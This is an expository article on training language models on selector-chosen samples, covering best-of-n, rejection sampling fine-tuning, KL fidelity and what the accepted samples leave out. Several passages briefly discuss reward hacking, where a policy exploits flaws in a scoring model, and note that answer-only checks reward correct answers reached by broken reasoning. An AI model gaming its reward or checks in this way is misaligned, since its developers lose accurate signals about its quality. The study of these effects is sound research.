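# What is lost when a selector's judgments are distilled into a policy

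## Selectors, policies and training on selected samples

A large language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a prompt and samples from them, so ten runs on one question can give ten different answers, some better than others. Developers generate many candidates, select the good ones using a separate test, scoring model or person, and then train the model on them so that it produces answers of that kind on the first attempt. Researchers call this last step distillation because a single pass through the model then does work that used to need many samples and a judge. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts the method among the most common and worst documented ways of fitting language models to preferences. Game-playing programs learned from search in much the same way years before ChatGPT.

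### Policies and selectors

A policy is a probability distribution over outputs for each situation. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) uses $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$ and the output is a whole response $y$. The probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). The base policy, $\pi_0$, is the one that produces the candidates before any training on selected samples. It has often been through several rounds of other training.

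A selector is whatever scores, ranks, accepts or rejects those candidates. The most common kind in chatbot training is the reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. It is trained on pairs of responses in which people marked the better one. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes two reward models built for Meta's chatbot, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model matched the human choice in 63.2% of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons. The match rate rose to 80.7% where raters had called one answer significantly better, and fell to 54.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, where they saw next to no difference.

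Unit tests run a candidate program on fixed inputs and pass or fail it. For *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed tests for 5,151 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, neither of which publishes its tests. They had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, discarded the tests that known correct solutions failed, and from the rest kept those that known incorrect solutions failed.

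A language model can also act as judge. In *OneSearch-VL* (2026), a paper on a research agent for images and video, GPT-4o compares each final answer with a reference answer and rejects it if it is wrong. A further check rejects attempts that made no effective tool call, contradicted what the tools returned, or repeated steps without making progress. Human raters can also judge responses directly. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert describes, a worker chats with a model, sees two possible replies and marks a preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers later reduce to better or worse.

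Tree search differs from the other selectors because it looks ahead from a position instead of grading a finished product. For the board game Hex, Anthony and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated games from the current position and chose the move the search had explored most. The rules of Hex determine who wins each simulated game, and the selector's judgment is the sum of those results.

### The cycle

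In the procedure Lambert describes, developers choose a set of prompts and have the base policy generate several completions for each. Successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt, at a sampling temperature (the setting for randomness) between 0.7 and 1.0. The selector scores every completion, and a rule then turns the scores into a training set. The choice of rule matters because it can leave some prompts out of training. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four completions each. Keeping the best completion per prompt gives one example for every prompt. Keeping the five highest scores overall takes two completions from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best completion scored only 0.6.

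Selectors that accept or reject lead to a threshold rule. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on an agent for weather reporting, gives an unusually exact one. An attempt qualifies if its answer earns full marks, the agent called the required tool, the infrastructure did not fail, and the output is well formed. The rule keeps at most two attempts per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. How many attempts there are to choose from depends on the base policy. The 4-billion-parameter model earned full marks with the required tool on 31.7% of attempts, compared with 55.0% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

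The last step is ordinary fine-tuning. *Masked Thought* (2024) writes the loss for a question $q$ and an accepted answer made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1};\, q).$$

Training lowers this number by making each token of the accepted answer more probable, given the tokens before it. Developers use the same next-token loss on human-written examples. The selector's score is not in the formula and affects training only through which texts enter the training set.

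Three procedures share this cycle and differ in how far they follow it. Best-of-n stops before the fine-tuning. The policy draws $n$ candidates and the user receives

$$y = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n} r(x, y_i),$$

the one with the highest reward $r$, in the notation of *Faster WIND* (2024). The model itself does not change.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning goes through the whole cycle once. In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding draws by a rule, so that the rest follow a distribution that is harder to sample. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely. Touvron and colleagues apply it to keeping the best of $K$ samples, while others keep every sample that passes. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates the second approach with a word problem whose accepted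 solutions all reach the answer 10, some in two calculations and some in one, with the equations arranged differently.

Expert iteration repeats the cycle, starting each round from the improved policy. In the Hex work, the network (the "apprentice") plays against itself to produce positions, the tree search (the "expert") finds a move for each, and the network trains on those moves. The new network then guides the next search toward promising lines, so the selector gets stronger along with the policy. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, combines search and imitation in the same way, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out.

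Language-model versions often leave the selector fixed. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of choosing samples, using five rounds and 96 samples at a time. The first keeps solutions whose final answer is correct. The second keeps the solution that a reward model scores highest. The third builds the solution line by line. The policy proposes 96 versions of each line, and a reward model that scores single steps picks one.

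### Measuring how close a copy comes

Fine-tuning on accepted samples moves the model toward the selected distribution, which is the distribution of outputs that results when the base policy samples and the selector chooses. Call it $\pi^\star$, and the trained policy $\pi_\theta$. The usual measure of the distance left between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it gives different numbers depending on which distribution comes first. Forward KL averages over the selected distribution:

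$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi^\star(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

It grows large when the selected distribution often contains an output that the policy almost never produces. Reverse KL averages over the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^\star) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}.$$

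This one grows large when the policy often produces something that is rare under the selected distribution. Both are zero only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, they are measured in nats.

Forward and reverse KL can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. Suppose the selected distribution gives 49.5% to each of two good answers and 1% to a bad one. Policy A gives 98% to one good answer and 1% to each of the others. Policy B gives 35% to each good answer and 30% to the bad one. Forward KL is 1.59 nats for A and 0.31 for B, so B is the better copy by that measure, even though it gives the bad answer far too often. Reverse KL ranks A first, at 0.63 nats to B's 0.78, although A has almost lost one of the good answers.

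The training method determines the direction of the KL divergence. For a selector that accepts or rejects samples, Dai and Du (2026) show in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the next-token loss on accepted samples equals the forward KL plus a constant that does not depend on the model's weights. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the base policy minimises the reverse KL. They write that if the model cannot match its target exactly, forward-KL training tends to spread probability over all the accepted solutions and may leave some on failures, while reverse-KL training avoids failures but may drop some accepted solutions.

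### Why developers distil

Best-of-n requires $n$ generations and $n$ scorings for every answer for as long as the model stays in service, while a distilled policy requires only one generation. The difference is large for models that reason at length. The mathematics samples in DeepSeek-R1's training data average about 6,100 tokens, so best-of-16 at that length would mean generating nearly 100,000 tokens per answer. Creating the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1 was a one-time expense of about 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at the rental price that Guo and colleagues assume. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *BOND* to make this saving by training a policy to imitate best-of-n directly. There is some evidence that the saving is real. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), four rounds of training on verified samples cut the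 accuracy gap between the sampling methods that use the least and most compute from about 20 points to about 6 on the number puzzle Countdown.

Another reason to distill a selector, besides cost, is that some selectors cannot run at deployment. The answer judge in OneSearch-VL needs a reference answer, which a user's new question doesn't come with, so the judge can benefit users only through training. The drawback, as Dai and Du note, is that a distilled policy needs retraining when the selector changes, whereas a developer who selects at the time of use can swap in a new selector at once.

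### Neighbouring practices

Training a policy on another model's text uses the same loss and similar-looking data as training it on its own selected samples. When the candidates come from the base policy itself, it could already produce every accepted text, so only the selection is new. *Marathoner* (2026) combines selection with another model's text. It had Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks, kept 40,820 successful attempts, and fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B on them. The student learns from both Kimi K3's working habits and the filter's judgments, and its later behaviour alone does not separate the two influences. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) moves further from selection by replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage of the earlier pipeline with on-policy distillation. The student writes the text and teacher models supply target probabilities for each token, without accepting or rejecting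 samples.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses a selector's scores as weights. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, draws a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Training then lowers the probability of answers that score below the average, whereas rejection sampling fine-tuning leaves them out. Touvron and colleagues describe two further differences, which they call breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many samples per prompt, while PPO, their reinforcement learning algorithm, draws only one. PPO has more depth because each sample comes from a policy that the previous step has already updated. They add that these differences are less pronounced when rejection sampling is repeated over several rounds.

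Other developers keep the selector. Lambert reports that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use techniques related to best-of-n. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) trains the policy to be used with best-of-n. Dai and Du explain that such a model needs only one good answer among its $n$ attempts, so it can vary the rest.

### Llama 2 and its successors

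Llama 2 is the best-known early case of the practice in a released chatbot. Touvron and colleagues trained five successive versions with human feedback. Up to the fourth, they used only rejection sampling fine-tuning; after that, they ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model before sampling again. At each stage they drew $K$ answers per prompt from the most recent model, scored them with the best reward model they had, and fine-tuned on the top answer. They estimated the possible gain from the gap between the best and the median reward, which widens with more samples because the best reward rises while the median stays the same.

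The third version of Llama 2 chat trained only on samples from the second, and it got worse at some things, such as writing lines that rhyme. Adding the top samples from all earlier rounds repaired this. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, went through the sampling and scoring. The smaller models trained on its selected answers, so the selector scored none of their own outputs in this step. Touvron and colleagues left the effects of this to future work.

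DeepSeek-R1 repeated the pattern on a larger scale. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues sampled several answers per prompt and kept the correct ones. They used rules to select answers where rules sufficed and DeepSeek-V3 as a judge elsewhere. They also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This gave about 600,000 reasoning samples, and they added about 200,000 samples on other subjects. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not been through the reinforcement learning, on the whole set, and used the same data to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families.

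*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for agents in the physical world, reports the same procedure between two stages of reinforcement learning, again with a restart from a clean pre-trained model. Its filter checks answers with the reward used in the earlier stage and favours questions on which the surviving attempts agree, to guard against lucky guesses. Because of the restart, the new model can get what the first stage taught only from the accepted texts.

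After fine-tuning, the developers could delete the reward model, the tests and the judge's instructions, and the policy would run as before. The policy contains no score or threshold. If Zephyrus-R1's rule favoring fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter responses survives at all, it survives only as a shift in next-token probabilities.

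## What an exact copy of the selector's choices would look like

Fidelity is how close a trained policy is to the selected distribution $\pi^\star$, so measuring it requires knowing $\pi^\star$. For best-of-n, $\pi^\star$ has an exact formula that depends only on the base policy's probabilities and the selector's ranking of the outputs.

### Best-of-n, one output at a time

Take a single prompt and suppose that no two outputs get the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one draw from the base policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns something no better than $y$ only if all $n$ draws are no better than $y$. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability $F(y)^n$. By the same reasoning it returns something strictly worse than $y$ with probability $F^-(y)^n$. The difference is the probability of returning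 $y$ itself:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives this form. A prompt with four possible answers illustrates it at $n = 4$.

| Answer | Base probability | $F$ | $F^4$ | Best-of-4 probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Second-worst | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.240 | 0.214 |
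| Second-best | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.416 |
| Best | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.344 |

Under best-of-4, the selector's top-ranked answer is not the most likely output, because four draws miss it 66% of the time and the second-best answer often wins instead. The top-ranked answer becomes the most likely output only from $n = 6$. All four draws land on the lowest-ranked answer 2.6% of the time, so an exact copy of best-of-4 would give that answer equally often. A policy that never gave it would be better by the selector's standard but would copy best-of-4 less accurately.

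A selector that only passes or fails outputs creates many ties. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, the formula still gives the probability of each tied group, and outputs within a group keep the proportions they had under the base policy.

Long responses call for a different form of the formula, since any particular response of several hundred tokens usually has a minute probability. $F$ and $F^-$ then nearly coincide, and the difference between their $n$th powers is close to

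$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) \approx n\,Q(x,y)^{n-1}\,\pi_0(y \mid x),$$

where $Q(x,y)$ is the output's quantile, the share of base-policy outputs that score no higher. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, work with this continuous version. At $n = 16$ it makes the very best outputs 16 times as likely as before and an output of median quality 2,048 times rarer. Sessa and colleagues give an exact version in which a correction factor replaces the leading $n$. The factor is 1 for the worst output and approaches $n$ for good outputs that are individually rare.

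### Win rate and distance from the base policy

The quantiles of base-policy outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-n therefore picks a quantile $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$, whatever the prompt and whatever the scores look like. The win rate is the average of $u$, which is $n/(n+1)$. Beirami and colleagues offer an intuition for this: draw $n+1$ outputs, hand $n$ to best-of-n and one to the base policy, and the best of them all belongs to best-of-n in $n$ cases out of $n+1$. The KL divergence of the selected distribution from the base policy takes one more line:

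$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For real models, whose outputs are discrete, both figures are upper bounds. The win rate is below its bound because best-of-n and the base policy sometimes return the same output, which counts as half a win. With the four answers, the win rate is 78.3% against a bound of 80%, and the KL divergence is about 0.59 nats against a bound of 0.64.

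Many papers treated the KL formula as exact before Beirami and colleagues showed that it is not. The formula is accurate when $n$ times the base probability of the chosen output is small, so that the same output rarely appears twice among the candidates, but it overestimates the divergence when that product is large. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. In the four-answer example, the divergence cannot exceed that of a policy that always gives the best answer, which is $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats. The formula exceeds this limit from $n = 27$. Beirami and colleagues found the same overestimate in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where it was already visible at around 20 samples. A distilled policy that stays much closer to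 its base than the formula predicts may therefore be a perfect copy on prompts with few plausible answers.

Win rate is an even weaker test of fidelity. A policy that always gives the second-best of the four answers wins 80% of comparisons, slightly more than best-of-4 itself, even though it never gives the best answer.

### Accepting above a threshold

A selector that accepts everything above a threshold produces a simpler distribution. If a fraction $w$ of base-policy outputs qualifies, each qualifying output has probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)/w$ and every other output has probability zero. This is the base policy conditioned on the output passing, so the accepted outputs keep their relative probabilities. For example, accepting the top two of the four answers gives the second-best answer two-thirds of the time and the best answer one-third, the same two-to-one ratio as before selection.

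Beirami and colleagues show that accepting only the top fraction $w$ of outputs gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$ and a win rate of $1 - w/2$. In the continuous case, an 80% win rate requires accepting the top 40% of outputs, which gives a divergence of 0.92 nats, while best-of-4 reaches the same win rate at 0.64. However, the threshold needs only 2.5 samples on average to produce an accepted output, while best-of-4 always needs four.

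Sriraman and Block (2026) defend conditioning in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They propose drawing many candidates and returning one at random from the top $1/M$ of them. As the number of candidates grows, the result approaches the base policy conditioned on its top $1/M$, whereas plain best-of-n keeps moving towards the extreme scores.

### The same target, reached by reinforcement learning

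Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the base policy. The solution is well known:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Best-of-n has this form too, because $Q^{n-1}$ is the exponential of $(n-1)\log Q$. In the continuous case, best-of-n is exactly the solution of a regularized reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the logarithm of the quantile and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. Sessa and colleagues show that this also holds for discrete outputs once the reward includes their correction factor. Choosing $n$ sets the penalty, with $\beta = 1/3$ for best-of-4 and $\beta = 1/15$ for best-of-16. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, add that best-of-n is not the solution of the usual problem, where the reward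 is the raw score.

The logarithm is steep near zero and flatter near one, so avoiding bad outputs raises the reward more than finding excellent ones does. With the four answers and $n = 4$, the exact reward rises by 0.80 from the worst answer to the next, then by 0.36, then by 0.17 from the second-best to the best.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found that the policy with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence from the base weights each output by $\exp(cQ)$, where $Q$ is the output's quantile and the constant $c$ sets the strength of the weighting. Best-of-n uses $\log Q$ in place of $Q$. Its win rate is less than one percentage point below the optimum at the same divergence, and the gap is largest at $n = 2$. At the divergence of best-of-4, their formulas give a win rate of about 80.4% for the optimal policy and 80.0% for best-of-4.

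Two policies with almost the same win rate and the same KL divergence can still differ greatly in how often they produce very bad outputs. Best-of-4 returns an output from the worst 1% of the base policy's outputs once in 100 million times, while the optimal policy at the same divergence does so about once in 2,700. Where rare failures matter, best-of-n is therefore much safer if the selector ranks those failures correctly.

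### What even a perfect copy lacks

The formulas depend only on how the selector ranks outputs, not on the sizes of the gaps between its scores. Suppose one reward model gives the four answers scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 0, 1, 2 and 10. Best-of-4 returns the favourite 34% of the time under either model. Regularized reinforcement learning on the raw scores, with $\beta = 1$, returns it 43% of the time under the first and 99.9% under the second. Best-of-n makes an output at the tenth percentile equally rare whether it is slightly clumsy or dangerous. Training on the selected samples cannot recover this difference, because their distribution does not contain it.

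Other selection rules keep some of this information. Soft best-of-n chooses randomly among the $n$ candidates, giving a candidate with score $r$ a weight proportional to $\exp(\lambda r)$, so a large lead in score counts for more than a small one. Ordinary best-of-n is the limit as $\lambda$ grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies soft best-of-n as a guard against flawed scores. A fixed threshold preserves only which side of the threshold each output fell on.

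Comparisons between prompts disappear as well. Best-of-n applies the same density $n u^{n-1}$ everywhere, so it shifts the policy as strongly on a prompt whose candidates differ only in polish as on one where half the candidates contain a medical error. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this kind of information cannot be reconstructed from rankings. In their proof, one model is better on a first prompt and another is better on a second. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both produce identical comparison data, so any training method must choose the same model for both, and one developer gets the model that is worse by their priorities.

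An exact copy would avoid part of this problem because it matches the selector's choices on every prompt. Real training brings the policy closer to the selector on some prompts and moves it further away on others. Whitfill and Slocum found that in one run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses, 27% of the validation examples ended with a higher loss than at the start.

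Pooling raw scores across prompts, for example by keeping the highest-scoring completions overall, does not straightforwardly restore the comparison. A reward model trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt learns only from differences within that prompt. Adding a constant to all its scores for one prompt would not change its training loss, but it could change which prompts have completions that are kept.

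The third omission is the selector's judgment of outputs that the base policy rarely or never produces. Best-of-n can raise the probability of any output by a factor of $n$ at most, a bound Sriraman and Block use in their proofs. An answer that the base policy gives once in a million attempts appears at most four times in a million under best-of-4, and an answer with probability zero stays at zero. Two selectors that disagree only about answers with probability zero have the same selected distribution. Sriraman and Block show that, even with flawless scores, it can take on the order of $M$ samples to match a policy that gives some good answers $M$ times as often as the base policy does. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that when scores are imperfect, any selection method may lose more true reward to the selector's errors the worse the base policy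 covers good responses.

Repeating the process raises the factor but doesn't remove the limit. An output at quantile $Q$ under the base policy is at quantile $Q^n$ under best-of-n, so applying best-of-n to a perfect copy of best-of-n is equivalent to best-of-$n^2$ on the original policy. Two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-16, which still gives zero probability to any output that had zero probability under the original policy.

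### Whether ranks are enough

Several researchers see losing the size of the scores as an advantage. A reward model's scores have no natural unit, yet reinforcement learning is sensitive to their scale. A target that depends only on the order of the scores avoids this problem, and Amini and colleagues expect it to be less sensitive to outliers too. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that it also resists reward hacking. Sriraman and Block question whether a true numerical reward exists at all when people only ever compare pairs.

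*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) gives a practical reason to replace raw rewards with their quantiles. Fitting the reinforcement learning solution directly requires its normalising constant, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. If raw rewards follow a normal distribution and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate of that constant takes about $10^{40}$ samples, because a few enormous terms dominate the sum. With quantiles, the constant is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$ for every prompt. The quantile method reached an average pass rate of 32.7% on LeetCode programming problems, compared with 26.1% for REBEL, which fits differences in raw reward. Using ranks cannot fully explain these results, because DPO and SimPO, which learn only which of two responses is better, scored 30.2% and 22.3%.

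Although best-of-n is immune to errors in the scale of a selector's scores, it is still vulnerable to errors in their order. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at $n = 64$ about half of all selections come from above the 99th percentile of scores, so a selector can rank nearly everything correctly and still make mistakes among the top-scoring outputs that best-of-n selects. They prove that if a selector's errors are heavy-tailed (occasionally enormous) and independent of true quality, the expected quality of the chosen output eventually falls back to the base policy's average as $n$ grows. Rescaling the scores does not prevent this, because it leaves their order unchanged. The conjecture about reward hacking therefore holds at most for hacks that inflate a score without changing the ranking.

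How much the missing sizes matter depends on how loss is measured. Huang and colleagues judge best-of-n by expected true reward and find it suboptimal. Sriraman and Block judge it by win rate and find it optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided $n$ is well chosen. These results are compatible. For example, a selector might rank first an output that is truly the worst of all and has base probability 0.001. The selector would be wrong about only 0.2% of pairs, but best-of-64 would return that output 6.2% of the time. This would lower the win rate by about six percentage points however harmful the output is, while the loss in expected reward would grow with the harm, without limit.

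Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, who otherwise favour win rate, concede that it is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale, since "a small win and a large win should mean different things". To test whether people can supply such a scale, Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much money an improved response would be worth. In a simplified setting with two models that differed on three prompts, training on these amounts favoured the model that the rater preferred overall in 90.3% of cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In full training runs, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time with the amounts and 51.1% with DPO. When each case was weighted by its stated value, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better where the difference was stylistic. The raters stated these amounts but never paid them, yet the amounts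 evidently carried information that the rankings lacked.

A reward model trained on pairwise choices estimates the size of preferences poorly, so best-of-n loses little by discarding those estimates. In the same experiments, Whitfill and Slocum compared the raters' stated amounts with the preference strengths that each trained model implied, and the error was 56% smaller for the model trained on amounts than for the one trained on comparisons alone. Best-of-n loses more with a unit-test suite, where the differences in size are real. It reduces the gap between passing nine tests out of ten and passing one to the same single step in rank as the gap between nine and eight.

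## What the accepted samples do not show

In *Marathoner*, a run earned a reward of 1 if it passed every unit test and 0 otherwise, so failing one test scored the same as failing nine. That difference is only part of what a selector leaves out of the training set. Kimi K3 worked on the tasks through three agent programs: Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. At one run per task in each program, the selector judged 159,000 runs, but the student trained on only about a quarter of them.

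### Rejected attempts

Fine-tuning on accepted samples lowers the probability of failures only indirectly. Because probabilities add up to one, making the accepted answers more likely makes other outputs less likely, but not necessarily the failures. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found on multiple-choice questions that training on correct answers did not significantly lower the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. Models trained with wrong answers as negative examples identified them more accurately. Training on correct answers probably leaves plausible wrong ones likely because the two share most of their wording, so the same updates raise the probability of both.

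Even so, training on accepted samples alone can improve a model substantially. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) had models give four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems per iteration. RAFT, a form of repeated rejection sampling fine-tuning, trained only on the correct answers, while GRPO also lowered the probability of wrong ones. A variant, RAFT++, corrects for changes in the policy since it generated the samples and limits the size of each update. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 23.6% before training to 52.3% with RAFT, 56.1% with RAFT++ and 56.3% with GRPO. With LLaMA-3.2-3B, RAFT++ reached 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%.

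RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and then fell behind. By then its entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability, had dropped much further than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the drop in entropy, because a policy that keeps giving similar answers finds few new ones. When they relaxed the upper limit on updates, entropy was more stable and RAFT++ did better late in training.

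Most of the narrowing does not show up in single-attempt accuracy. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from correct attempts and another only from incorrect ones. They measured how many test problems each model solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

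| Trained on | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

The AIME contest has only 30 problems, so a 3.3-point difference is one problem. The drop on MATH from 96.9% to 91.2% is more reliable, and the selector's verdicts do not explain it, because an exact copy of an accept-or-reject selector would keep all correct answers, including unusual ones, in their original proportions.

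Zhu and colleagues trace the difference to the gradients. Reinforcing a correct answer raises the probability of its tokens and lowers that of every alternative, including the opening tokens of other correct solutions. Penalising a wrong answer takes probability from its tokens and spreads it over the alternatives in proportion to the probability they already had. Learning from failures alone therefore depends on the base policy having good alternatives. This may be why Xiong and colleagues got a different result with LLaMA-3.2-3B, which started at 13.1% accuracy. Under plain policy-gradient training, dropping the problems on which all four answers were wrong produced a large improvement.

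Rejected attempts also contain sound work. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to mark the wrong steps in failed software-repair runs, which the student then saw as context but did not train on. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, discarding failed runs improved the resolution rate by 2.4%, while keeping their sound steps improved it by 3.7%, to 32.2%. For mathematics, *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) puts wrong attempts and the correct one in a single training text, linked by short prompts to reflect. BoNBoN, the best-of-n training method from Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, trains on one rejected candidate per prompt, the worst, by pairing it with the best.

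Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, went further and trained students to imitate wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-14B scored 63.8% on mathematics after training on wrong mathematics solutions and 68.2% after training on right ones. But on general reasoning, it scored 75.8% with the wrong solutions and 65.9% with the right ones. The mathematics result fits *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), where a model trained on 19,000 wrong solutions trailed one trained on 19,000 right ones by 5–10%. Tian and colleagues attribute the gain in general reasoning to the variety of the errors. But when they had Gemini-2.5-Pro classify the rejected mathematics solutions, it put 2,599 of 3,660 in a category called "Evaluation System". If that label refers to faults in the checking, many of the supposed mistakes were sound solutions that the selector rejected.

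### Prompts on which nothing passed

When every attempt at a prompt fails, the prompt drops out of the training set. Suppose the base policy solves each of 100 easy problems 60% of the time and each of 100 hard problems 5% of the time, and makes eight attempts at each. On average, the easy problems yield 480 accepted answers and the hard ones 40, so the hard problems supply only 8% of the data. About 66 of the hard problems yield nothing, since $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. Keeping at most one answer per problem reduces the imbalance to about 100 easy answers and 34 hard ones, but the 66 problems are still missing.

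With equal numbers of attempts, a prompt's weight in the training loss is proportional to its acceptance rate $w(x)$. Apart from a constant, fine-tuning on the pooled samples minimises

$$\sum_x w(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^\star(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Training therefore moves the policy most towards the selected distribution on prompts where the base policy already passed most often. Best-of-n does not have this bias, because it returns one answer for every prompt, but with a pass-or-fail checker it would return a wrong answer on those 66 hard problems.

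In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same bias in MetaMathQA, a widely used training set. Its makers had sampled new solutions to the MATH training problems and kept the correct ones. At the hardest of five difficulty levels, 51.1% of the problems had no accepted solution. That level had the most problems in the original set but supplied only 10.5% of the new samples.

Their remedy is to keep sampling the hard problems. One version, Uniform, continues until each problem has 40 correct answers. Another, Prop2Diff, sets each problem's quota in proportion to its failure rate, up to 192. They compared both with ordinary rejection sampling, using about 590,000 training examples in each case. For Llama 3 8B, Prop2Diff raised accuracy on MATH from 39.7% to 46.6% but lowered it on GSM8K, a set of easier school word problems, from 81.7% to 81.1%. The average gain over six benchmarks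 was 4.5 points for this model but about one point for Llama 3 70B and for a model already specialised in mathematics. Adding just one correct answer for each hard problem did little to improve MATH accuracy. The full method took about 150 million samples, or 160 days on one A100 GPU.

*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of a schedule that saves effort on easy problems. The model tries every problem twice, then makes 10 attempts at each one still unsolved, then 100 at each one that remains. A problem with a 5% success rate would still be unsolved after all 112 attempts only about once in 300 times.

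Extra sampling cannot help with problems that the base policy never solves. The selector has rejected every answer to them, but the accepted samples do not record those rejections, so the policy is not trained to decline to answer.

### Right answers reached by wrong steps

A check of the final answer accepts any reasoning that reaches the correct answer. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had human raters look for mistakes in a 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K solutions whose final answers were correct. After training on samples selected by final answer, 19.8% of these solutions contained a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% after training on human-written solutions, which give feedback on every step. The two models' final answers were wrong about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%). The raters disagreed a good deal, but the model trained on selected samples had the higher rate of reasoning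 errors whether the count included only errors that both raters saw (7.9% against 4.8%) or errors that either saw (31.7% against 18.0%).

One accepted solution calculates how many face masks a man uses every two days. It gets six masks a day, includes the statement that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies six by two to reach the correct answer, 12.

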